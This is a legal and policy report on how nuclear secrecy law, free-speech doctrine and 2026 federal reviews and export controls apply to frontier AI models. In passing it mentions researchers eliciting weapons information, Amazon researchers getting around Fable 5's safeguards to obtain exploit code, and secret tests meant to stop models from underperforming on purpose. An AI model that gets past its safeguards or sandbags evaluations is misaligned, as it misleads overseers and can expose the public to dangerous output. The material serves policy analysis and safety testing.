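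Some lawmakers seem to see the Act more as a source of ideas for protecting AI than as a law that already covers it. An amendment that the House Rules Committee (2026) published in June would have officials consider limiting the spread of highly advanced AI systems with practices borrowed from the Energy Department's handling of Restricted Data. Those practices would already apply if the weights of such systems were Restricted Data.

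### A developer that hosts a filtered model

When a company runs the model on its own servers and the answer gets past its content filter, the company is the party that most plausibly communicated the answer. The model cannot commit a crime, and the user only received the answer. The company could compare itself to a telephone network, which isn't responsible for the messages it carries, but the company's model composed the answer.

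Courts have begun to consider a similar problem in libel law. In July 2026 Google failed to end a lawsuit by the activist Robby Starbuck over false statements its AI had made, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The ruling only lets the case continue, but it suggests that a company may have to answer for words that none of its employees wrote.

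#### What the company had reason to believe

The government would find it much harder to prove the company's state of mind, because probably no employee saw the answer before the user did. The "reason to believe" offense requires that the company had reason to think someone would use the data to injure the United States or benefit a foreign nation.

Zhang and Henderson think that a developer's own warnings could help the government prove this. They quote Anthropic's October 2024 statement that it believed the world was "substantially closer" to real risks from frontier models in areas including nuclear weapons. Warren treated the publisher's state of mind as more or less settled once the information proved dangerous, and such a statement, combined with that reasoning, might be enough.

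This argument seems to reach its conclusion too easily. A general warning about future models gives nobody reason to believe that a particular user will misuse a particular answer. Accepting the argument would also penalize developers for candor, since a company that had never discussed the danger would be legally safer than one that had studied it. OpenAI has made a related point in a lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, saying it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

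Starbuck also has to address Google's state of mind. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses what Calvert calls a "sensational" theory for proving that Google acted with actual malice, based on chatbot output that allegedly incriminated the company. In libel law, actual malice means knowing that a statement was false or recklessly ignoring that possibility. A prosecutor in a nuclear case might likewise cite a model's output describing its answer as sensitive, but a model can generate that description for almost anything, and it does not show what anyone at the company knew.

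The content filter's records would be better evidence of what the developer knew. If the filter flagged the conversation, and an employee read it and let the user continue, the developer could hardly claim ignorance. The filter helps the developer show that it tried to prevent disclosure, but it also creates a record of what the developer learned.

#### What a court could order

Without prosecuting, the government could ask a court to order the company to block the answer or suspend the model, arguing that the next user to ask would receive Restricted Data. According to Zhang and Henderson, the Secretary of Energy or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could first subpoena the developer to evaluate the model's outputs.

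The order would be hard to draft because federal procedure requires an injunction to describe what it forbids in reasonable detail, and a detailed description of the principle would itself be Restricted Data. The judge could seal that part, but then only employees with clearances could read it, and they would have to build a filter without being able to explain to their colleagues what it blocks. The judge might instead forbid any output on a whole area of physics. This order would be easier to write and obey, but it would block a great deal of harmless material.

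### A developer that releases open weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, users download them and generate the design principle on their own computers rather than receiving the answer from the developer. The developer has communicated Restricted Data only if the weights incorporate it, so the case could depend on whether the model memorized the principle or derives it when prompted.

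If the weights do incorporate nuclear weapons design information, a developer that publishes them is in a worse position than a company with a hosted service, because anyone who puts a file on the open internet has to expect foreign governments to download it. The remaining issue is whether the developer had reason to believe the file contained anything those governments could use. A developer that found the information in its own tests and released the model anyway would be in serious trouble, while one that never tested for it would have a good defense. The Act therefore creates a bad incentive for developers not to test.

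Zhang and Henderson write that the Act might already be "a hard stop to releasing certain capable models". An injunction before release would resemble the one in *The Progressive* case in timing, since a finished file would be awaiting publication. But officials would have to know about the model in advance and have an expert find the design information in it.

After release, a court could order the developer to take down its copy, but this would do little because other people would already have theirs. The government dropped its case against *The Progressive* once a single newspaper had printed Chuck Hansen's letter, and a popular model would spread much further. American courts also have little power over Chinese developers, whose open-weight models Americans can easily download.

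### An independent researcher who gets the answer

Researchers who obtain nuclear weapons design information while testing a model for weaknesses face a difficult decision about what to do with it, but they have probably committed no offense by asking for it. The Atomic Energy Act does not forbid producing Restricted Data, and receiving it is an offense only if the recipient intends to injure the United States or benefit a foreign nation.

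Telling the developer seems to be the responsible course, but it would technically communicate possible Restricted Data to people without clearances. The researchers would have good reason to expect the developer to fix the problem, so they should face little risk of criminal liability. A cautious university lawyer might still advise them against telling the developer.

Publishing is riskier. A paper that quotes the model's answer as an example of dangerous output shows that its authors think the answer is dangerous, which comes close to the state of mind a prosecutor must prove. It is much safer to report only that the model gave a worrying answer, but then other researchers cannot check the claim.

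Researchers could also ask the Department of Energy for guidance. Its rules let anyone write to the Director of the Office of Classification with a question about classification policy. The Director is to make every effort to respond within 60 days, and officials may not retaliate against anyone for asking. This is useful for general questions, such as how to store transcripts. If the researchers want to publish the model's answer, they need the separate review before release, and the Department could tell them not to publish.

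A court could restrain the researchers as it restrained Morland, but they would have a better case because, unlike him, they had not toured weapons plants or interviewed government employees. They could also argue that the answer was hardly a secret if a public chatbot would give it to anyone who asked. The government would probably reply with the reasoning in Warren's second opinion, which held that weapons reports left by mistake on an open library shelf had not entered the public domain. An answer that a model gives once in a thousand attempts is harder to find than a book in a library.

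### A government tester who recognizes the answer

A tester from the NNSA faces much less uncertainty, because the tester can recognize the principle as correct and may know that it is already classified. If the model gives its answer to someone with the right clearance in a secure facility, nobody has disclosed anything to an unauthorized person.

The tester then has to treat the transcript as secret. If no existing guide covers the subject, the Department of Energy requires the transcript to be protected at least at the Secret level until the Director of the Office of Classification rules on it. This applies even if the model learned everything from public sources. The Department warns its staff that open literature may contain still-classified information, and requires review of documents that draw on potentially classified parts of it.

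The tester is less free to speak than anyone else in this situation. Telling the company's engineers that the model's answer is correct would be a knowing disclosure, so the tester, unlike the developer, could not plead ignorance.

The test may also change the developer's legal position. Once officials warn the company, even vaguely, it can no longer say that it did not know its model could produce nuclear weapons design information. If the government went to court, its best evidence would be the tester's sworn statement, which most of the company's staff could not read.

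### Whether model output is speech

How far the First Amendment limits all this depends partly on whether a model's words are speech, which American courts have not settled. The best-known ruling came in a lawsuit against Character Technologies, whose chatbot had seemingly encouraged a teenager to kill himself. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output, comparing its AI characters to video game characters. On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway of a federal trial court in Florida refused to dismiss the claims on that ground, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025).

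Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech, but she did not hold that it wasn't. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free speech organization FIRE, calls her analysis cursory. FIRE urged her to allow an immediate appeal and argued that the law must protect AI output as it protects expression made with any other tool. The parties settled out of court, so the case will not produce an appeals court ruling on the question.

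Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* reported in July 2026 that courts had still given no definitive guidance on the question. It cites a well-known argument that language models' output is not speech because they string words together by probability, without intending to communicate anything. Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&D* that the rights belong to the human user and not the model. They think the First Amendment probably protects text that people use a model to create.

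Restricting chatbot output also affects people's freedom to receive information, as a commentator named Branum points out in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. If output had no protection, she argues, the government could require chatbots to recognize only two genders. This is a good reason for courts to protect output in general, because controlling what chatbots write about politics would give the government enormous power. But an unpublished weapon design would not necessarily get the same protection as a political opinion.

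Rulings on other kinds of AI and automated systems in 2026 also leave the matter open:

- In September a federal judge refused to suspend a Minnesota law that lets the state fine companies whose technology enables users to make nude images of real people. According to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*, he found that the balance between the two sides' interests "weighs heavily in favor of the state". An appeals court temporarily blocked the law in October, as MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reported.
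- In August a federal trial court in San Jose ruled against several large technology companies in a dispute over recommended content. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) strongly criticizes the court for protecting a company's decision to block speech but not its decision to recommend it. If courts applied the same distinction to chatbots, a developer's filter might have more protection than the answers that pass through it.
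- In the Florida State University case, OpenAI has raised the First Amendment as a defense. A victim's widow told the court that it cannot shield the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

Whether a model's answer counts as speech matters least to a researcher. An article about the answer is the researcher's own speech, even if the answer itself was not speech. An injunction against the article would be a prior restraint, and the government would have to meet the same heavy burden as in 1979.

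Whether a hosted model's output counts as speech could determine how strictly a judge reviews an injunction against the company hosting it. If the output is speech, the government would probably have to show direct, immediate and irreparable harm. Otherwise, the company's main protection might be the wording of the Atomic Energy Act.

Model weights have the weakest claim to First Amendment protection. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. They rely on *Bernstein*, an encryption case in which the appeals court protected source code but did not extend that protection to object code, the version of a program that machines run. Weights do seem closer to object code, but the court considered only source code and its decision was later withdrawn, so the case is weak support for any rule about weights.

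### Whether classifying weights would take property

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. Model weights are probably such property. They can potentially be trade secrets, according to the intellectual property blog Written Description (2025), and the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984) that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment. Monsanto complained that the government might reveal its secrets, whereas classification would keep the weights secret but stop their owner from using them.

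If officials seized and kept the weights, the company would have a strong claim to compensation. They would more likely leave the weights with the company and forbid it to let people without clearances use them. Courts usually judge such restrictions under *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), considering the economic damage, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and the character of the government's action.

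The economic damage would be severe, since a general-purpose model is worth little if hardly anyone may use it. The government could argue that the company should have expected restrictions, because nuclear information has been secret by law since 1946. The company would answer that it had built a chatbot, not a weapons laboratory. The character of the action favors the government, because courts are reluctant to make the government pay for preventing a public danger. The Supreme Court remarked in *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992) that owners of personal property, unlike landowners, ought to expect that new regulation might make it commercially worthless.

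The government would probably defeat a developer's claim for compensation, though less easily if it had classified an entire model over one answer that a filter could have blocked. A developer that had already released the model's weights would have an even weaker claim, because it would have given up the trade secret itself. A successful claim would bring the developer money but would not lift the classification.

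Congress lets inventors seek compensation for a patent secrecy order. The Atomic Energy Act has no comparable scheme for private information that the Secretary classifies, and the SILEX decision did not lead to a ruling on compensation.

### Whether the Act overrides state AI laws

Zhang and Henderson argue that the Atomic Energy Act may also limit what states can do about nuclear risks from AI. Their example is SB 1047, a California bill that the legislature passed in 2024 and the governor vetoed. It would have made developers of large models liable for certain catastrophes, including mass casualties from nuclear weapons. Under field preemption, a federal law can cover a subject so completely that states may not regulate it, even in ways that do not conflict with federal rules. Zhang and Henderson think this may be true of nuclear information, partly because the Act has no savings clause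 (a provision that preserves state law).

The argument that the Atomic Energy Act preempts state law is probably right about a state law that tried to decide which weapons information is secret, but it seems to go too far when applied to liability. The Act's section on cooperation with the states leaves them free to regulate for purposes "other than protection against radiation hazards", although this clause applies only to that section. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee Corp.* (1984), the Supreme Court let a jury award punitive damages under state law against the operator of a plutonium plant, even though nuclear safety is a federal responsibility. A state law that makes a developer pay for a disaster resembles that award more than it resembles a secrecy rule.

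Disclosure laws could conflict with the Act more directly if a state required a company to publish test results containing Restricted Data. California's SB 53, which LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* gives as an example of an AI-specific state law, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. But it lets them remove details to protect national security or comply with federal law, so a company should normally be able to obey both SB 53 and the Act.

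The First Amendment may not be much of an obstacle to such laws. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) describes a ruling on another California law, A.B. 2013, which requires developers to disclose information about their training data. The court treated the requirement as a disclosure about a commercial product and concluded that it was probably constitutional.

A general federal ban on state AI laws would affect states far more than the Atomic Energy Act does. Congress considered a ten-year ban in its 2025 budget bill. Such proposals often exempt "generally applicable" laws, but LawAI finds little agreement among experts about what the phrase means. A ban with that exemption would presumably still allow an ordinary negligence suit over a nuclear disaster, but it might block SB 53.

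### Whether legal risk discourages independent testing

There is little direct evidence that the Atomic Energy Act stops people from testing models on nuclear weapons. No prosecutor seems to have charged anyone over a model's answer, and no researcher seems to have said publicly that the Act ended a project.

The public tests, however, have a gap in their coverage of nuclear weapons. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a widely used benchmark from 2024, has more than 3,000 questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity but none on nuclear weapons, despite its name. Outside testers have published results mostly on biology. OpenAI did write nuclear questions, but for its own tests of its o1 model.

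Fear of the law is only one possible explanation. Researchers may think biology is more urgent, since a malicious person can obtain a virus more easily than plutonium, or they may lack anyone who can write the questions. Virologists have published tests in their own field. Nuclear engineers could do the same for civilian reactor physics, and legal risk does not explain very well why they have not.

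Lack of expertise and legal risk are hard to separate as obstacles to independent testing on weapon design, because the law keeps the answers from outsiders. An outsider could write a question and have several models debate it, but would never learn which was right. The law may therefore prevent most independent testing of this kind even if no one is afraid of breaking it.

Zhang and Henderson worry most about smaller developers. "Backchannel conversations" with officials might work for a few large companies, they write, but others need a clear way to get their models tested. They want the government to set thresholds for when a model raises nuclear secrecy problems, and to tell developers how to check for them. Guidance could also reduce developers' incentive to avoid looking for problems, especially if it explained how to report a dangerous answer without risking prosecution. But the thresholds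 would have to be fairly general, because a precise list of the information a model must not contain would help readers identify the secrets.

They also ask whether restricting information is the right approach. If ordinary people can use models that reconstruct nuclear secrets, governments might do better to concentrate on preventing later steps toward a weapon, such as acquiring nuclear material.

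A bill in Congress would make testing routine, but only for large companies. U.S. Congress' *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act* (2026), introduced in the House on July 27, would direct the NNSA to set up a program to evaluate advanced AI systems. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (2026), national laboratories would test whether models generate sensitive nuclear information or get around their safeguards. Developers would have to give the testers secure access and technical information, and the bill would protect the developers' trade secrets. The program would last seven years, with annual reports to Congress.

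The bill covers only developers that have invested at least $2 billion in AI over the previous five years, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs. This would spare small companies the cost of taking part, but it would also exclude the companies that Zhang and Henderson think most need a way to reach the government's experts. A start-up can also release open weights, and may be able to build on a larger company's published model for far less than $2 billion.

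## Proposals to classify AI research and the federal review of models in 2026

The Atomic Energy Act applies to an AI model only because of what the model might reveal about nuclear technology. A law that classified AI research itself would go much further, covering mathematics and training methods unrelated to weapons. Congress has not passed such a law, but the idea appears in an investor's account of a meeting with federal officials and in a detailed legal proposal. In 2026 the government also began a program to review frontier models before release and has kept much of the process from the public.

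### Andreessen's account of a 2024 meeting

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI start-ups, met Biden administration officials in May 2024. He described the meetings that December to the journalist Bari Weiss on a podcast for The Free Press. He said he told the officials that they could not restrict mathematics that was already public. By his account, they replied that the government had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War and that entire branches "went dark" as a result. He said they told him they would do the same to the mathematics behind AI if they decided it was necessary.

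Andreessen retold the story in another interview, which Mind Matters quotes. He said the officials replied, "We classified entire areas of physics during the Cold War," and that they would do the same for "math or A.I." if they needed to. In both versions, the officials describe something they thought they could do, not an actual plan.

The evidence that officials made the remark is thin. Their names are not public, and none of them seems to have confirmed or denied it. Andreessen also had a stake in the argument. According to TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024), the meetings were a large part of why he endorsed Donald Trump. TechCrunch's *Sam Altman disputes Marc Andreessen's description of AI meetings with Biden administration* reported that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, contradicted his account. But Altman seems to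 have disputed whether officials wanted to control AI through a few large companies, and he may not have addressed the remark about physics.

The advocacy group MRC Free Speech America (2026) reports that in March 2026 David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, replied "True" to Andreessen's comments. Sacks gave no evidence in his post. An official may well have said something like what Andreessen described in the middle of an argument, but that would not make it government policy.

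The officials would also have lacked the legal power. The government-control test in the executive order on classification excludes most private research, and the Atomic Energy Act covers only nuclear subjects. A president could drop the test, but only Congress could make it a crime for a private mathematician to publish. The account of nuclear history is also exaggerated, because the government declassified much basic nuclear science and universities kept teaching and studying it.

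### A legal plan for classifying AI research

In their September 2025 paper, Mark and Scher examine how Congress could adopt two policies restricting AI without losing in court. Under approval regulation, a developer would need the government's permission to train or release certain models. Under research classification, agencies could make AI findings secret, even those made outside government, and anyone who published them would face consequences similar to those for publishing other classified information. Mark and Scher consider both policies sound but do not say that lawmakers should prioritize them over others. They want to prevent the development of AI systems that escape human control, stop malicious groups from misusing AI and protect America's lead over its rivals.

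Mark and Scher treat the Atomic Energy Act as an administrative precedent because Congress used it to give an agency authority over research on a whole subject, including private research. They compare computer chips to fissile material and advances in algorithms to nuclear science. As possible evidence that nuclear secrecy worked, they note that no terrorist group or other non-state organization is widely reported to have a nuclear weapon.

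The scarcity of plutonium and enriched uranium could explain that record just as well. If chips play the role in AI that fissile material plays in nuclear weapons, controlling chips might achieve more than classifying algorithms. The comparison is inexact, though, because a better training method can reduce the number of chips a developer needs, which gives the government a stronger reason to care about methods.

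Mark and Scher argue that a new law would be necessary because of the major questions doctrine. Under this doctrine, courts expect an agency to show clear permission from Congress before it makes decisions of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher also warn that ordinary rulemaking may be too slow for AI.

#### The First Amendment problem

Mark and Scher expect courts to treat the enforcement of research classification as a "classic prior restraint". Labeling a paper classified would not itself be a prior restraint. The Pentagon Papers were already classified when *The New York Times* obtained them, and the restraint began only when the government went to court. To stop publication of an AI paper, the government would have to show that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm.

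In *The Progressive* case, the government could cite the destruction hydrogen bombs had caused in tests. Mark and Scher concede that AI had caused no comparable destruction when they wrote, and might still have caused none by the time a court had to rule. They conclude that a restraint would survive only where the government had hard evidence. University research would have strong First Amendment protection, and commercial research might have somewhat less.

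This severely limits their own proposal, because most AI papers are several steps away from any disaster. A more efficient training method might make every later model slightly more capable, including harmful ones, but the government could hardly prove that publishing it would lead directly to a catastrophe. It would have a better chance with a paper that explained how to remove the safeguards from a particular dangerous model. A law confined to such papers would leave most AI research unrestricted.

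Prosecuting authors after publication could reveal more secrets at trial. Mark and Scher note that prosecutors seldom use the Atomic Energy Act even when it applies. Ben-Ami Kadish, who was arrested in 2008, had given an Israeli agent documents that included Restricted Data, but prosecutors charged him with espionage instead.

Mark and Scher think that requiring approval for models would be easier to defend. If courts treated it as a licensing system for speech, the system would need four safeguards:

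- clear standards for granting or refusing approval
- prompt decisions
- a right to challenge a refusal in court
- a burden on the government to justify the refusal

They also rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid people from training two designated terrorist groups in peaceful conflict resolution. The government did not have to prove that either group was about to attack the United States. Courts might similarly let the government restrict a model's release because of what someone could later do with the model.

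### Objections to classifying AI research

Much of the relevant knowledge is already public or held in other countries. Unlike atomic research in 1946, AI research has mostly developed in companies and universities, many of them abroad. Andreessen says he made a similar objection to the officials, telling them that open-source AI was "just math and code on the internet".

The objection has less force for a new discovery known to only one laboratory. Companies already keep such discoveries as trade secrets, and classification would add background checks and criminal penalties for leaks. But classification would delay rivals only until they made the same discovery themselves. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could find the same software vulnerabilities that had led the US government to restrict Fable 5. The comparison was narrow, but it suggests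 that American secrecy would sometimes protect very little.

Classification would also exclude many of the people who do AI research, because foreign citizens generally cannot get US security clearances. The export controls of June 2026 briefly had a similar effect. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the ban on foreign nationals covered the company's own employees. A permanent ban would encourage foreign researchers to take their knowledge to laboratories in other countries.

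AI methods are also hard to classify because they have so many uses. The Atomic Energy Act can define its subject fairly narrowly, but a similar definition for AI, such as all data concerning the training of advanced models, would cover medical research and university courses. Lawmakers could limit the definition to methods for the most capable models, but the same methods often work for smaller ones, and any threshold would soon be out of date.

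The same is true of a finished model's capabilities. Finding a software flaw helps both the attacker who wants to exploit it and the engineer who wants to fix it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift its June restrictions on Anthropic, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

### The June order on voluntary review

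The White House's executive order of June 2, 2026, deals with models rather than research. It lets the NSA director, after consulting other officials, decide which models are "covered frontier models" based on their cyber capabilities. Developers can ask the government whether a model qualifies. They can also let officials examine it for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and work with officials to choose those partners. A May draft would have given the government 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

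The order is public, but it requires the process for measuring models' cyber abilities to be classified. The government can classify the tests and their results because they are its own work, but the models remain unclassified.

Keeping the tests secret makes it harder for developers to train models to do well on them, or to do badly on purpose. But it also keeps developers from reliably determining on their own whether a model is covered, and outsiders from checking whether the NSA treats companies equally.

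Secrecy also means the public must rely on second-hand accounts of the results. Senator Mark Warner said General Joshua Rudd, the head of Cyber Command, had told him that Anthropic's latest model broke into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. Straight Arrow News' *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI* corrected a version of the story that later spread on social media. Without a published test report, readers cannot tell what the model was allowed to do or which systems it was tested on.

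The White House included a sentence saying that nothing in the section on reviewing models authorizes mandatory licensing. This only partly reassured developers, because officials kept their powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

### The June directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring a license before it could give any foreign national access to either model, even inside the United States. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) and Reuters both reported from copies of it.

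Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models, but he did not explain what had prompted the letter. Anthropic said at the time that it had received only verbal evidence of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It later said that Amazon researchers had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested other models, including much weaker ones of its own, and found that they could do the same. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested and approved Fable 5 before its release. If that is true, passing the government's tests protected Anthropic for less than a week.

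#### What was secret

The government kept its letter and its reasons from the public, but it did not classify the models. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department fairly often sends companies private "is-informed" letters telling them that they need a license for particular exports, mostly semiconductors and related equipment going to China. The letter to Anthropic evidently did not impose the secrecy that classification would, since Anthropic announced the order on the day it arrived and Bloomberg published the letter four days later.

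#### Whether the directive was lawful

Lutnick relied on two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The department's own regulations let it require licenses where there is an unacceptable risk that foreign military intelligence will use an item. This licensing rule applies to certain countries, but Lutnick used it to restrict foreign nationals of all countries, including allies.

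Giving someone access to a model probably does not count as an export, since customers never receive the weights. The Commerce Department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown also points to a bill in Congress that would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters think the department lacks that power now.

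Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the possible government reply that access might eventually give away much of the technology through distillation, in which a foreign company asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The export rules weaken this argument considerably, because they do not treat showing a foreigner object code as an export, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The article also suggests that Anthropic might have used the exclusion for published information, although the company had never published the models' weights.

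Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress in July that other agencies had not formally reviewed the action and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). A quick decision may be useful in an emergency, but if there had been a review before the government cut off customers worldwide, it might have turned up Anthropic's point that other models could do the same thing.

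#### How the restrictions ended

Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23. Three days later, Lutnick sent a second letter, which let listed partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a license. In the letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". The government lifted all the controls on June 30, which may have left the court with little to decide.

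Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards. The company had good reasons of its own to cooperate, and it had worked with government testers for almost two years. But these commitments were only partly voluntary, because the company made them just after the government had shut down its newest products.

Other developers could draw the same lesson. On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. OpenAI said it did so at the government's request and called it a "short-term step".

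In July, CNBC cited two unnamed people who said that the administration was deciding which organizations could use new frontier models. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes their account and notes that the White House called participation voluntary. Both descriptions could be accurate if companies were free to refuse but expected trouble if they did.

### The framework that officials finished but did not publish

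The June order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary review, and on August 3 the White House said they had finished on time. It would not disclose the framework's contents. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the tests and the thresholds for covered models are classified, but the framework itself is not. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

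The government does not need classification authority to withhold an unclassified document, because it can simply choose not to publish it. Someone could request the framework from one of the agencies under the Freedom of Information Act, though the agency might claim an exemption. The companies that saw the draft may have agreed to keep it confidential, or they may have seen no advantage in releasing it.

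Officials have a good argument for keeping the thresholds secret, but it does not apply to everything a framework would normally contain. They could publish how a developer applies, how long a review takes and how to dispute a decision without helping anyone attack a computer. Mark and Scher think a compulsory licensing system would need similar safeguards. The government can say that it does not need them because participation is voluntary, but this becomes less convincing as the government puts more pressure on developers to take part.

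The review's secrecy probably favors large companies. Techdirt writes that small start-ups, safety advocates and outside researchers lacked basic information about the review, and that it would reportedly exclude open models. If it does exclude them, it will miss the models that are hardest to withdraw after release.

The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. He asked, among other things, which models it covers, who has access to the framework, and whether participating developers can still share models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release.

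### Reports that the NSA slows unreleased models

In August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part in the voluntary program (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

On December 6, VandeHei (2026) reported in the Axios article *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and "occasionally slows" them. He added that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models", and compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. He named no source for these claims and did not identify the models or the law that officials used.

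The wording is ambiguous. "Pulled back" could include Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the government publicly restricted. "Rejected" suggests that officials blocked a release entirely, but no such case seems to be publicly known. VandeHei also attributes the rejections to the administration as a whole, so the NSA may have supplied only the technical assessment.

If the report is accurate, both the findings and the government's decision to act on them were secret. The government could easily classify the findings because they were the NSA's own work. Its authority to stop a release is much less clear, since the June order does not provide it. Officials could have sent another private export-control letter or asked a company to wait. A company might well agree without being ordered to, especially after what happened to Anthropic in June.

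There is a reasonable case for giving the NSA the job. VandeHei considers it the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the most capable models properly, and a model that could help attackers might do great damage if officials publicly discussed its abilities. But the Energy Department at least announced that it had classified parts of the SILEX process. The NSA could similarly publish how many models it has reviewed and how many releases it has asked developers to delay.

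Two days after the Axios article, the NSA said that it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). It was responding to reports that it had asked companies to pause research on breaking encryption, so it is unclear whether the agency also meant to deny delaying particular models.

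## AI discoveries in cryptography and the pause requested by the NSA

In 2026, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI who were testing unreleased AI models found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies told the government and kept the details from the public. The NSA reportedly asked them to pause the research that had begun with these discoveries. No official is publicly known to have classified the findings, and it is doubtful that any existing law would allow it.

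### From private warnings to proposed rules

Internet encryption relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set but extremely slow to solve. The widely used RSA system, for example, is safe only as long as nobody can quickly find the two large prime numbers multiplied together to make a key. A weakness in the underlying mathematics is a way to solve such a problem faster than experts thought possible. Engineers cannot patch it like a software bug and usually have to replace the encryption method wherever people use it.

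According to VandeHei, the companies and the Trump administration had been discussing the subject privately since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work.

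The companies stopped at different times. In a Reuters story published by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), one of two unnamed sources said Anthropic had been holding off since October, and both said Google's cryptography research had effectively come to a standstill in November. OpenAI's date is less clear. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) cites a report by The Information, from about the end of November, that OpenAI had kept its AI away from the mathematics of breaking encryption. Reuters' sources said all three companies had complied, but VandeHei was not sure that every company had.

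The NSA may not have wanted the research to end altogether. *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (Grubbs, 2026), an essay by an academic cryptographer who opposes the restrictions, cites a Financial Times report that the agency had asked the companies to confine further work to small teams cooperating with it.

#### The warning of December 2

The public learned of the discoveries on December 2, when the NSA and two other federal cybersecurity offices announced that AI companies had reported findings that affect the security of some encryption now in use. The offices said the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". But in a separate notice the same day, the NSA called them "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026).

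Both descriptions could be true. A weakness might be usable only by a government with enormous computing power, or only after more research, and still be serious for anyone who must keep secrets for decades. The NSA warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to read later. But the agencies did not explain the difference between the descriptions, so outsiders had to guess how serious the weakness was.

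The NSA urged the owners and operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand future quantum computers. *Feds: AI firms disclosed ‘recent discoveries’ on cryptography* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the accompanying guidance told operators to find and remove several methods the government had not approved for those networks, including some widely used to secure websites and sign software. The NSA did not say that anyone had broken or weakened these methods.

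#### The joint statement of December 5

Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement confirming that the government had been referring to their findings. They said their researchers had found the weaknesses separately, reported them promptly and consulted officials closely on "what to disclose and when". They had also restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They did not name the affected algorithms. Grubbs notes that the New York Times later identified elliptic-curve cryptography, another widely used family of methods, as an area of concern.

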